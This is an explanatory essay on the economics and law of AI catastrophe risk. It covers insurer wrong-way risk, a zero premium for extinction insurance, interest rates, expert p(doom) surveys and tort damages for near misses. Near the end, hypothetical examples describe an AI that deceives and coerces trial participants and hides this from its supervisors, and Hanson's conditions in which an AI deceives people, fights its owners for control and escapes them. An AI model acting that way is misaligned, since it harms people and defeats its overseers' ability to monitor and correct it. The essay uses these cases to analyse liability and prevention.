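Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because an earthquake rarely affects the rest of their portfolio. Reti and Weil concede that AI bonds would lack this advantage, because a disaster severe enough to trigger a payout would probably also make AI shares fall sharply.

One proposal is for investors to protect themselves by betting against technology shares. A fund with $100 million of AI bonds might bet against $250 million of shares. If a disaster wiped out the bonds and cut share prices by 40 percent, the bet would earn $100 million, offsetting the loss. But if shares rose by 40 percent in a year without a disaster, the fund would lose $100 million on the bet, about seven to ten times its coupon for the year.

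Insurance against AI losses carries what banks call wrong-way risk, the risk that whoever owes a payment will be weakest when it falls due. Buying fire insurance from a next-door neighbour carries the same risk, because a fire that destroys one house may also destroy the other.

The American insurer AIG is the best-known case. Before 2008, one of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives a regular fee and pays out if a bond defaults. Almost $80 billion of these contracts covered securities backed largely by home loans. AIG's life insurers also lent out some of their bonds in return for cash and invested much of it in mortgage securities. When American house prices fell, AIG lost money on both the contracts and the investments.

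AIG had also agreed to hand over cash if the securities it covered lost value or its own credit rating fell. Rating agencies downgraded it on September 15, 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Without the rescue, many banks that had bought protection against a mortgage crash might have lost that protection during the crash.

Specialist bond insurers made a similar mistake. MBIA and Ambac built their business on guaranteeing bonds from American cities and states, then began to guarantee mortgage securities too. Their guarantees were valuable because both companies had the highest credit rating. Both lost that rating in 2008 as mortgage losses grew, which made their guarantees on city bonds less valuable, even though the cities hadn't made the bad loans. Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

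The same crash shows a risk in the proposed safety index, which Reti and Weil compare to credit ratings. Rating agencies had given their highest grades to many of the mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks selling them had paid for the grades. A safety index would be more reliable if developers couldn't choose their own assessors.

Insurers that sell AI liability policies don't normally have to hand over cash when share prices fall, so they would have more time than AIG did. But they could still end up owing more than their assets are worth.

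### An insurer that can survive either loss but not both

An insurer with $100 billion of assets and $70 billion of liabilities has a surplus of $30 billion. The table shows what happens if an AI disaster adds $20 billion of claims, if the insurer's investments lose 15 percent of their value, and if both happen together.

| Situation | Assets | Liabilities, including new claims | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
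| Before the disaster | $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion |
| AI claims only | $100 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion |
| Investment losses only | $85 billion | $70 billion | $15 billion |
| Both | $85 billion | $90 billion | −$5 billion |

If the insurer divided its remaining assets among everyone it owed in proportion to their claims, they would get about 94 cents on the dollar. A homeowner whose house had burned down would lose money because of an AI disaster, unless another insurer or the government made up the difference.

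An AI disaster and a market fall are much more likely to hit an insurer in the same year if the disaster causes the fall. If each had a 1 percent chance per year and they were independent, they would coincide about once in 10,000 years. If the disaster always caused the fall, they would coincide about once in 100 years, so an insurer that treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of both by a factor of 100.

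More generally, let S be the insurer's surplus, A its assets and f the fraction of their value that the assets would lose in an AI disaster. The insurer can pay at most S − fA in AI claims without becoming insolvent. In this example, that is $30 billion − $15 billion = $15 billion, or half its surplus.

### How much insurers have invested in AI

A 15 percent loss would be severe for a typical insurer, which owns far more bonds than shares. The EU's insurance regulator found that the median European insurer had 50.7 percent of its assets in bonds and 6 percent in shares at the end of 2025 (EIOPA, 2026). If those shares lost half their value, the insurer would lose 3 percent of its assets.

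Regulators don't appear to have published a total for insurers' investments in AI, so estimates have to start from the markets in which insurers invest. The Federal Reserve has published a related figure for the largest American banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that this figure covers large technology firms, data-centre developers and others involved in financing advanced computing, including utilities.

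American insurers held $9.6 trillion of cash and investments at the end of 2025 (Wong and Vento 2026, *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion*). They are among the largest buyers of corporate bonds, and technology companies now sell many more of these to pay for data centres. Advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of investment-grade bonds sold by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023, according to a Chinese news article's summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 figures (樊 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). More than $1.1 trillion of advanced computing's public debt was outstanding by October. An insurer that bought new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in proportion to the market would put almost a third of that money into AI, although it would still own many older bonds.

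Insurers also lend to data centres privately, and these loans are harder to track. Private placements, which borrowers sell directly to a few investors, made up 23.4 percent of American insurers' bonds in 2025 (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, requires more detailed reports on these investments from 2026. It has also begun to examine the credit risk of data centres. Insurers may be exposed to data centres both as investors and through the policies they sell (PropertyCasualty360, 2026).

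Highly illiquid credit made up 20 percent of US life insurers' $4 trillion of bonds and loans, according to an estimate by the rating agency Moody's cited in Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026). Much of this credit is unrelated to AI. Euro area insurers had €211 billion in private credit (loans from investors other than banks), according to Private Equity Wire's *ECB says no systemic private credit risk*. That was only 2.3 percent of their assets, according to The Portugal Post (2026), but a few large companies held most of it.

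An insurer may have more invested in one technology company than it realises. The asset manager Voya's *Insurance Themes* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that owns shares in Meta, bonds issued by Meta, debt from a Meta data centre and a loan for its AI chips. Different managers might make these investments without noticing the overlap. Company accounts don't always show the full exposure, because much of the spending happens through leases and separate companies. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that don't appear as debt in the big technology companies' accounts.

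Some insurers may soon also promise to pay if AI debt defaults. Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026) describes the bank's attempt to buy protection on more than $10 billion of loans for AI infrastructure. An insurer that sold this protection, covered a developer's liability and owned data-centre bonds could lose money in three ways from a single disaster. Its position would resemble AIG's on a much smaller scale.

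The best official estimate of a similar shock comes from an ECB simulation in May 2026, which combined losses on private credit, further losses on loans to software companies and a fall in wider markets. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that insurers lost more than banks or pension funds in absolute terms, partly because they held more shares and other lenders would be repaid first. Asia Business Daily's *ECB* puts insurers' losses at about 4 percent of total assets. At that rate, the insurer in the earlier example would lose $4 billion, so it could pay $20 billion of AI claims and still have $6 billion of surplus. But the ECB simulated a private credit crisis, and an AI disaster might also stop companies from using the data centres that insurers helped finance.

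Other evidence is fairly reassuring. In June, EIOPA (2026) described European insurers' exposure to private credit as relatively limited overall and their solvency as strong. NOLHGA (2025), an association of American life insurance guaranty funds, summarises a Federal Reserve report that found that life insurers relied unusually heavily on borrowed money, while property and casualty insurers' reliance on it was at a historical low. Property and casualty insurers, which sell most liability policies, would therefore be better placed to pay AI claims, although some insurance groups include both kinds of company.

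Avoiding AI investments wouldn't fully protect an insurer. Trout and colleagues point out that AI companies have produced about three-quarters of US stock market returns since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that a market crash would spread to the rest of the economy. An insurer that owned only supermarket shares and office buildings would still lose money in a deep recession.

### What safe collateral can and can't protect

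An AI catastrophe bond largely avoids wrong-way risk because investors pay up front, but only if the collateral keeps its value. Before 2008, some catastrophe bonds invested the collateral in riskier securities and relied on a bank to cover any loss. Lehman Brothers had this role for four bonds. When it went bankrupt in September 2008, investors discovered that the collateral was worth less than they were owed. Most later bonds have used safer assets, such as government debt and funds that hold it.

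Collateral protects only the catastrophe bond's own payout. If the disaster costs more than that, insurers may have to sell investments to pay the remaining claims. An insurer that needs $20 billion after its investments have fallen by 10 percent must sell what was worth $22.2 billion before the disaster. If many insurers sell at once, prices fall further. The Chicago Fed's *Assessing Life Insurers' Interconnectedness Through Corporate Credit Investments* (2026) cites research showing that this happened in 2008, when insurers with similar portfolios tended to sell the same corporate bonds. Life insurers have since moved more of their money into private debt, which is usually harder to sell quickly.

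The money could also be safe but out of reach. If attackers used AI to shut down the payment system, the special company might be unable to sell its assets or send money to victims who needed it for rent and medical care. It could keep accounts with several banks in different countries, but this would help less if the banks used the same software, and even safe collateral would be useless if nobody survived.

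Government debt could lose value too. A disaster that cost a country trillions of dollars would reduce its tax revenue just as it had to borrow more for emergency aid. If interest rates rose by two percentage points, a ten-year government bond would lose roughly 15 percent of its value, but a three-month one would lose only about 0.5 percent. The special company can therefore avoid most of this loss by holding short-term debt, but that wouldn't protect it from a default or high inflation. If prices doubled before victims received their money, $500 million would buy only half as much.

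Insurers would suffer more from a fall in government bonds, which make up about 26 percent of the median European insurer's assets. They hold these bonds partly to offset losses on riskier investments. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) already warns about growing exposure to both AI and government debt, and notes that many advanced economies have high debts and that their borrowing costs have risen. A government that promised to pay for AI disasters would also face wrong-way risk, because it would need to borrow the most when investors might be least willing to lend.

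## An insurance policy against human extinction

Safe collateral can protect a payout from a market crash, but not from a disaster that kills everyone who could receive it. An insurer could still sell a policy that pays $1 trillion if humanity dies out, but nobody would be left to claim the money, so competition would push the premium almost to zero however likely extinction was. Such a premium would give developers no reason to make their systems safer, and a government would need another way to estimate what the danger costs society.

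### Why the premium would be zero

Fire insurance costs more when fires are more likely. On a $1 billion policy, the insurer's expected payment is $1 a year if the annual chance of a fire is one in a billion, and $100 million a year if it is one in ten. On a $1 billion policy against human extinction, the expected payment is zero at either probability, because no one would be left to make a claim, enforce it or pay it.

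Even an insurer that was sure humanity would die out next year would lose nothing by selling the policy. If it charged $1 million, a rival could charge $500,000 and keep all of it as profit. The two would keep undercutting each other until the premium covered only the paperwork. Buyers wouldn't pay more than that either, since they could never collect.

Financial theory leads to the same conclusion. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) write the price of an asset as the expected value of M × Y, where Y is what the asset pays in a given outcome and M is how much investors today value an extra dollar in that outcome. They set M to zero after extinction because they assume people don't value payments nobody will be alive to receive. If extinction has probability p, the policy is worth p × 0 × Y, which is zero however likely extinction is.

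A law that forced developers to buy the policy wouldn't change this. If regulators also made the insurer hold capital against the policy, the premium would rise to pay for the capital, but by the same amount whether the chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in ten. Replacing the insurer with the state wouldn't help either, because governments are also judgment-proof against extinction, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

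A policy could instead pay earlier, for example once an AI-designed virus had killed a million people. Its price would reflect the chance of a million deaths, but most such disasters might stop well short of extinction.

### Two different claims about extinction

No sum of money could make up for extinction, which is another reason people call it uninsurable, but that doesn't explain the zero premium. Suppose a parent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying this year buys $500,000 of life insurance. The money can't make up for the parent's death, but the children can spend it, so the insurer has to charge at least $500, and more if the parent takes up a dangerous sport.

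The premium for extinction insurance would be zero even if scientists discovered that the yearly chance of extinction was exactly 1 in 5,000. The common claim that nobody can know this probability therefore doesn't explain the zero premium, and uncertainty of that kind usually makes insurance more expensive, as explained earlier. Better evidence about AI could help a government decide what to do, but it couldn't make this insurance work.

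### A collapse that leaves survivors

If civilisation collapsed but some people survived, they could still make claims, but the insurer might have lost its staff and records, and there might be no courts to enforce the contract. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) describes a social collapse as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. This can happen because a modern economy depends on many carefully matched parts. A disaster that destroyed a tenth of an insurer's offices, banks and telephone lines might therefore stop it from paying any claims.

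The premium for this cover would be above zero, but it would be hard to interpret because it would depend on both the chance of a collapse and the chance that the insurer survives to pay. Suppose a policy pays $1 million after a collapse, the chance of a collapse is 1 percent a year, and the insurer has a 5 percent chance of surviving one. The expected payment is $500 a year. It would also be $500 if the chance of a collapse were 0.1 percent a year and the insurer had a 50 percent chance of surviving.

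The premium could fall as the danger grew. If the chance of a collapse doubled to 2 percent, but collapses became so severe that the insurer would survive only one in a hundred, its expected payment would drop to $200.

It is also unclear what the money would be worth. People who have lost most of what they own value an extra dollar more than they did before, provided it still buys something. If shops and banks had stopped working, survivors might have no use for dollars and would probably prefer food, fuel or a safe place to live.

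### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson suggested trading tickets to a refuge, which people could use during a catastrophe. *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a refuge in a place such as a mine, with years of food and power. It would always house forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Each ticket would entitle its holder to one of the amateurs' places during a particular period, and people could buy and sell tickets years ahead.

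Each refuge would have a matching resort, with similar living conditions but little protection. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a later Overcoming Bias post, Hanson imagines a cheap hotel near an airport with the refuge dug beneath it. A $2 million shelter could support 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year.

Comparing the prices of the two tickets removes some influences unrelated to disaster, such as interest rates and the local economy. Suppose a week at the resort costs $500 and a week in the refuge costs $600, so a refuge ticket is worth 1.2 resort tickets. If it later becomes worth 1.4, the extra people pay for protection has doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4 resort tickets. This suggests traders think the refuge is twice as likely to save them as before, as long as nothing else about it has changed.

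Traders could also buy tickets that were valid only if a government adopted a certain policy. If refuge tickets were worth less relative to resort tickets with the policy than without it, that would mean traders expected the policy to make a disaster less likely. Hanson's example is a plan to engineer the climate, but a government could assess a rule for AI developers the same way.

A reader objected that in a crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets, and judges might not stop them. Hanson accepts that a refuge might turn ticket holders away. He argues that prices would still be useful if holders had a substantial chance of getting in, unless the policy being considered also changed that chance. The larger concern in *futarchy xrisks and near misses*, an online essay about using markets to guide policy, is that people are irrational about such dangers and that markets do little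 to correct this.

Refuge tickets seem better suited to pandemics than to a loss of control over AI. A sealed mine might keep out a virus, but an AI system trying to kill everyone might find the mine. If no refuge could protect its residents, the ticket would be as worthless as the insurance policy, and traders who expected such a disaster would pay nothing extra for it. Ticket sales also wouldn't pay for the whole scheme, so Hanson expects it to need a subsidy.

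### Interest rates and the fear of extinction

A loan is a simpler way to bet on survival. As a commenter on Overcoming Bias points out, someone who expects the world to survive past a certain date can lend money now and collect it with interest afterwards. The borrower can spend the money before any disaster and repays it only if both of them are still alive. A lender who would normally accept 3 percent interest, but sees a 1 percent chance that everyone will die before repayment, needs to charge about 4 percent.

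*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save, so lenders have less money to offer and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. The same thing happens if people expect AI to make them rich, because they can spend more now and still live well later.

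Economists summarise this relationship in the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. The term ρ measures how much less they value the future than the present, and it rises with the chance of death. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent a year raises the interest rate from 3 to 31 percent.

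In an earlier online version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated the real interest rate implied by a published forecast of AI progress. The forecast put the yearly chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at 2 percent until 2030 and 4 percent by the 2040s. They assumed that such AI would have a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30 percent. The 30-year real interest rate in their model was 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without transformative AI.

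The actual American rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. By March 31, 2026, it had risen to 2.75 percent, according to Halperin in an interview with the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called this the highest rate in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and thought central banks' fight against inflation was probably the main cause. Halperin concluded that investors aren't confidently predicting an AI revolution within the next few decades.

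The interest rate is a very poor measure of extinction risk. In the model, it rises only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent when the chance that transformative AI kills everyone goes from zero to 100 percent. The change is small because investors have reason to save less whether they expect to become very rich or to die.

The evidence for the theory is also much stronger for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, and survey data from 89 countries support the link. But Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment increased life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease,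 which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who has read a warning about AI may not react like a person diagnosed with Huntington's disease, and may carry on saving for retirement. Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors could instead lower interest rates, because people would save more to protect themselves.

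Some economists doubt that AI-driven growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. This can happen if shareholders receive most of the gains and people who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer.

Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading developers released major AI models. Yields on some bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and the fall lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

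Yields should have risen if good news about AI progress had mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, but they fell. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release could mean a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance investors assign to an extreme outcome. But the model counts both extinction and a world of unlimited plenty as extreme. The same fall in yields could also be explained by slower expected growth, or by a belief that AI will improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. These results are reasonable evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show how likely investors think extinction is.

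Prices may also correct slowly if investors are wrong. A trader who expects extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but makes money only if other investors come to agree before the disaster. Borrowing to spend now avoids this problem, though few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at the rate the government pays.

### What AI researchers estimate

Markets provide no clear probability, so most estimates come from asking experts. The largest survey that Jones (2025) cites in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was above 10 percent.

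In an earlier survey, from 2022, the median estimate among 738 respondents was 10 percent. Chow and colleagues point out that the researchers who chose to answer may have been more worried than those who didn't, and report that economists tend to be less pessimistic.

Individual experts differ even more. Anthropic's chief executive has given a range of 10 to 25 percent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate is among the lowest, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025).

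These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The 2022 survey question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent might have had in mind a future in which humans survive but no longer control their own affairs. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that existential risk is broader than extinction because it also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

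The annual risk also depends on the time period. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.1 percent a year, but over ten years it is about 0.5 percent a year. No AI system has ever caused an extinction, so nobody can check whether researchers' past estimates were accurate. The surveys show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are a poor basis for choosing between an estimate of 1 percent and one of 10 percent.

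### The value of a statistical life

A government can estimate what a risk costs society if it knows the probability, even if nobody can sell insurance against it. The usual method starts with what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. If a million people would each pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. According to Jones, American agencies use values of $10 million or more when deciding whether safety rules are worth their cost.

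A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would cause an average of 8,200 deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. At $13 million per death, the expected cost is

$13 million × 8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000 ≈ $107 billion a year.

At $10 million per death, the cost would be $82 billion. A government could use such a figure to set a fee on developers. Unlike the insurance premium, the cost rises with the probability. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be $107 trillion, close to what the world produces in a year.

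That comparison shows why the method works less well at this scale. It is suited to cases where people give up a small part of their income to avoid a small risk. Someone might pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, but very few people have $13 million to pay to avoid certain death. At $13 million each, the lives of everyone on Earth would be worth about $107 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's output. Nobody could pay that sum, so it is better to treat it as a way of comparing risks than as an amount of money.

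The American figure may also be wrong for the rest of the world. People in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety, and an average value of $2 million per life would reduce the cost of the one-in-a-million risk to about $16 billion. But many people would object to a government using lower values for poorer countries, because it would be treating the deaths of people there as less important.

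Scholars also disagree about how to value very small risks. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested that people might ask for no compensation for bearing a tiny enough risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of lawsuits that tried to stop a particle collider from starting up, replies that a life doesn't become less valuable because the chance of losing it is small. That is a good reason not to ignore a one-in-a-billion risk to everyone, but it doesn't make the one-in-a-billion estimate more reliable.

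Adding up the value of eight billion separate lives also ignores the fact that extinction leaves no survivors. When one person dies, others can raise the children and continue the work. Counting future people would make the cost far larger. *The Black Hole Case* values each year of life at $129,000 and assumes a stable population of six billion, so each further year of human existence adds about $774 trillion. The total then depends mostly on how long humanity would otherwise have survived and whether future people should count.

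### Weitzman's unbounded losses

The economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem with estimating the cost of extreme disasters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he showed that if losses have a fat enough tail, the expected loss can be infinite even when the worst outcomes are very unlikely.

Let c be people's consumption as a share of today's, and suppose economists measure their welfare as −1/c. Halving consumption doubles 1/c. The table gives each outcome's contribution to the expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by 1/c.

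| Consumption falls to | 1/c | Contribution if each chance is half the last | Contribution if each chance is a quarter of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 2 | 1% × 2 = 0.02 | 1% × 2 = 0.02 |
| One-quarter | 4 | 0.5% × 4 = 0.02 | 0.25% × 4 = 0.01 |
| One-eighth | 8 | 0.25% × 8 = 0.02 | 0.0625% × 8 = 0.005 |

If the chances halve at each step, every step adds another 0.02, so the total grows without limit. If they fall by three-quarters instead, the total never exceeds 0.04.

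Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when we don't understand how a system works, because experience includes too few extreme events to rule out even worse ones. His example was climate change, where he gave a rough 5 percent chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and stressed how crude the estimate was. The argument could apply to AI too, since we have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is.

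He kept the total finite by capping it at a value for civilisation as a whole, similar to the value of a statistical life. The answer depends heavily on that value, which he described only as "presumably very big".

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the result holds only under limited conditions. Other critics pointed out that Weitzman had asked how much people would sacrifice to pass a tiny, guaranteed amount of consumption to the future. The first unit might be infinitely valuable if future people could otherwise have nothing, but later units would be worth less, so the best total sacrifice would be finite.

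In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) finds this reply unconvincing because no policy can guarantee that future people will have something to consume. If even the best policy leaves a fat tail, the amount worth sacrificing can be infinite too. But Millner accepts a different criticism, that the result depends on welfare falling without limit as consumption approaches zero. Other plausible measures of welfare give a finite loss even with fat tails.

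Tests with climate data have been inconclusive. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of their three models didn't support Weitzman's result, while the third did with enough weight on the future. Weitzman's mathematics is correct, but it doesn't follow that society should spend everything it has on preventing disasters. An estimate that ignores the most extreme outcomes could still be far too low.

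### How much prevention is worth

Jones avoids infinite losses by asking how much people alive today should spend to protect their own lives. He compares AI with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's economic output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many AI experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of yearly output (about $85,000).

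The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best amount is 15.8 percent of output every year, which reduces the chance of extinction to 0.67 percent. If the original risk is only 0.5 percent, the best amount is still 8.3 percent a year.

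Jones also gives a rough test for whether any spending is worthwhile. Let ξ be the share of the avoidable risk that a year's output would remove, T the number of years before the danger, and W the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of output. The first dollar is worth spending if ξ × T × W exceeds 1. In the main example, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, W would fall to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so it would be best to spend nothing.

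Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including extinction risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, or more than $2 trillion a year for the United States. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

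The average therefore depends on a guess about how well safety spending works. Jones has no data on how much another $100 billion would reduce the risk, and developers might not be able to spend that much usefully in a year. The results are stronger evidence that a large budget could be justified than that 8.1 percent is the right amount.

Jones gives no weight to future generations in these estimates. In the main example, counting as many future people as are alive today raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent of output. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without counting people who might live in the distant future.

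Growiec and Prettner reach even higher figures by asking what society would pay to avoid extinction, rather than what it should spend on safety work that might fail. In their model, if nobody could stop AI development, society would be willing to give up almost all its consumption to prevent certain extinction. Even if the risk were as low as LeCun's estimate, it would give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year.

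They also ask under what conditions society should develop transformative AI. If such AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year but might kill everyone as soon as it took over, then by their main calculation, society should develop it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers are about 18 to 36 times as high.

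## Extra damages for smaller accidents as a way to reach uninsurable risks

If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody could sue its developer. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award extra damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay for the disaster it had risked. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, thinks this could make developers pay for risks that no insurer can cover. The plan works only if dangerous systems cause small accidents before large ones, and some of the most dangerous systems may not.

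### How the extra damages would work

Courts usually order compensatory damages, which pay for the harm a victim has suffered. They can add punitive damages to punish or discourage bad conduct. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, compensatory damages make a company pay for only a tenth of the harm it does, and punitive damages could cover the rest. Weil extends this reasoning to catastrophes, after which victims might collect nothing.

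In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as an extra $20 million each.

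Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the extra damages S that one victim receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable disasters. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

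Suppose a developer's conduct has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. N is then $100 million and CT is $1 million. If the accident happens, its victims together have $100 million of ordinary compensation. With only one kind of accident, EP equals EA, so the extra damages are

$100 million × ($100 million / $1 million) × 1 = $10 billion.

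The developer has a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

The formula discourages developers from preventing only the small accidents. If the developer halved the chance of the accident but left the disaster just as likely, the extra damages would double to $20 billion and its expected payment would stay at $100 million. If it halved the chance of the disaster instead, the extra damages would fall to $5 billion and its expected payment to $50 million.

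If the same conduct could cause two kinds of accident, the kind more closely related to the disaster would carry larger extra damages. Suppose each kind has a 0.5 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, and EP is 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The extra damages would be about $16.7 billion for the first and $3.3 billion for the second, and the developer's expected extra damages would still total $100 million.

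Weil isn't consistent about CT. He also suggests that courts estimate it from the harm the system actually did, which in the example would make it $100 million instead of $1 million. The extra damages would then fall to $100 million and the developer's expected payment to $1 million, a hundredth of the expected harm from the disaster. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because $2 billion is the right award only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10 percent chance, the award should be $20 billion.

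### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a cruder version a year earlier in *Foom Liability* (2023). The paper is concerned with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every complete disaster, because so many things have to go wrong for the disaster to happen. For instance, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail. If developers had to pay more for closer misses, they would also work harder to prevent the disaster.

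Hanson's formula for the total damages is D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose the values of M and F. N is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
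- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 3. If the clinical trial system met three conditions, total damages for its $10 million of harm would be ($1 million + $10 million) × 3³, or about $300 million. With five conditions they would be about $2.7 billion, and with all eight about $72 billion. If F were 2, the total for all eight would be about $2.8 billion. Hanson hopes that people who disagree about the danger could accept the formula and argue only about M and F.

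In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil objects that many of the conditions in Hanson's formula are matters of degree and that weighting them equally is arbitrary. A court might struggle to decide whether a system that wrote part of its own training code was "self-improving". Making a disaster less likely also doesn't reduce what a developer owes under the formula unless the developer removes one of the conditions or prevents some of the smaller accidents. But the formula's result would be easier to predict than a jury's estimate of the chance of extinction. Weil accepts that legislators could write a simple formula into law if researchers found one good enough.

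### Constitutional limits and other legal obstacles

Trout objects that Weil's plan would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way and require a major change affecting all of American injury law. It might also violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

Weil mostly agrees about the difficulty. Courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Courts also have no precedent for basing the award on harm that didn't happen. Due process concerns have made them reluctant to allow punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, although Weil notes that some precedents support allowing them. The extra damages are 100 times the compensation in the $10 billion example and 200 times in the clinical trial.

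A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had already criticised parts of this doctrine, arguing that punitive damages should depend on the chance that a company escapes liability, but courts didn't adopt their approach. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his own plan. A state could remove the malice requirement and warn developers in advance about the extra damages. The warning might address part of the constitutional concern, because companies would know what they could owe, but courts could still find the award too large.

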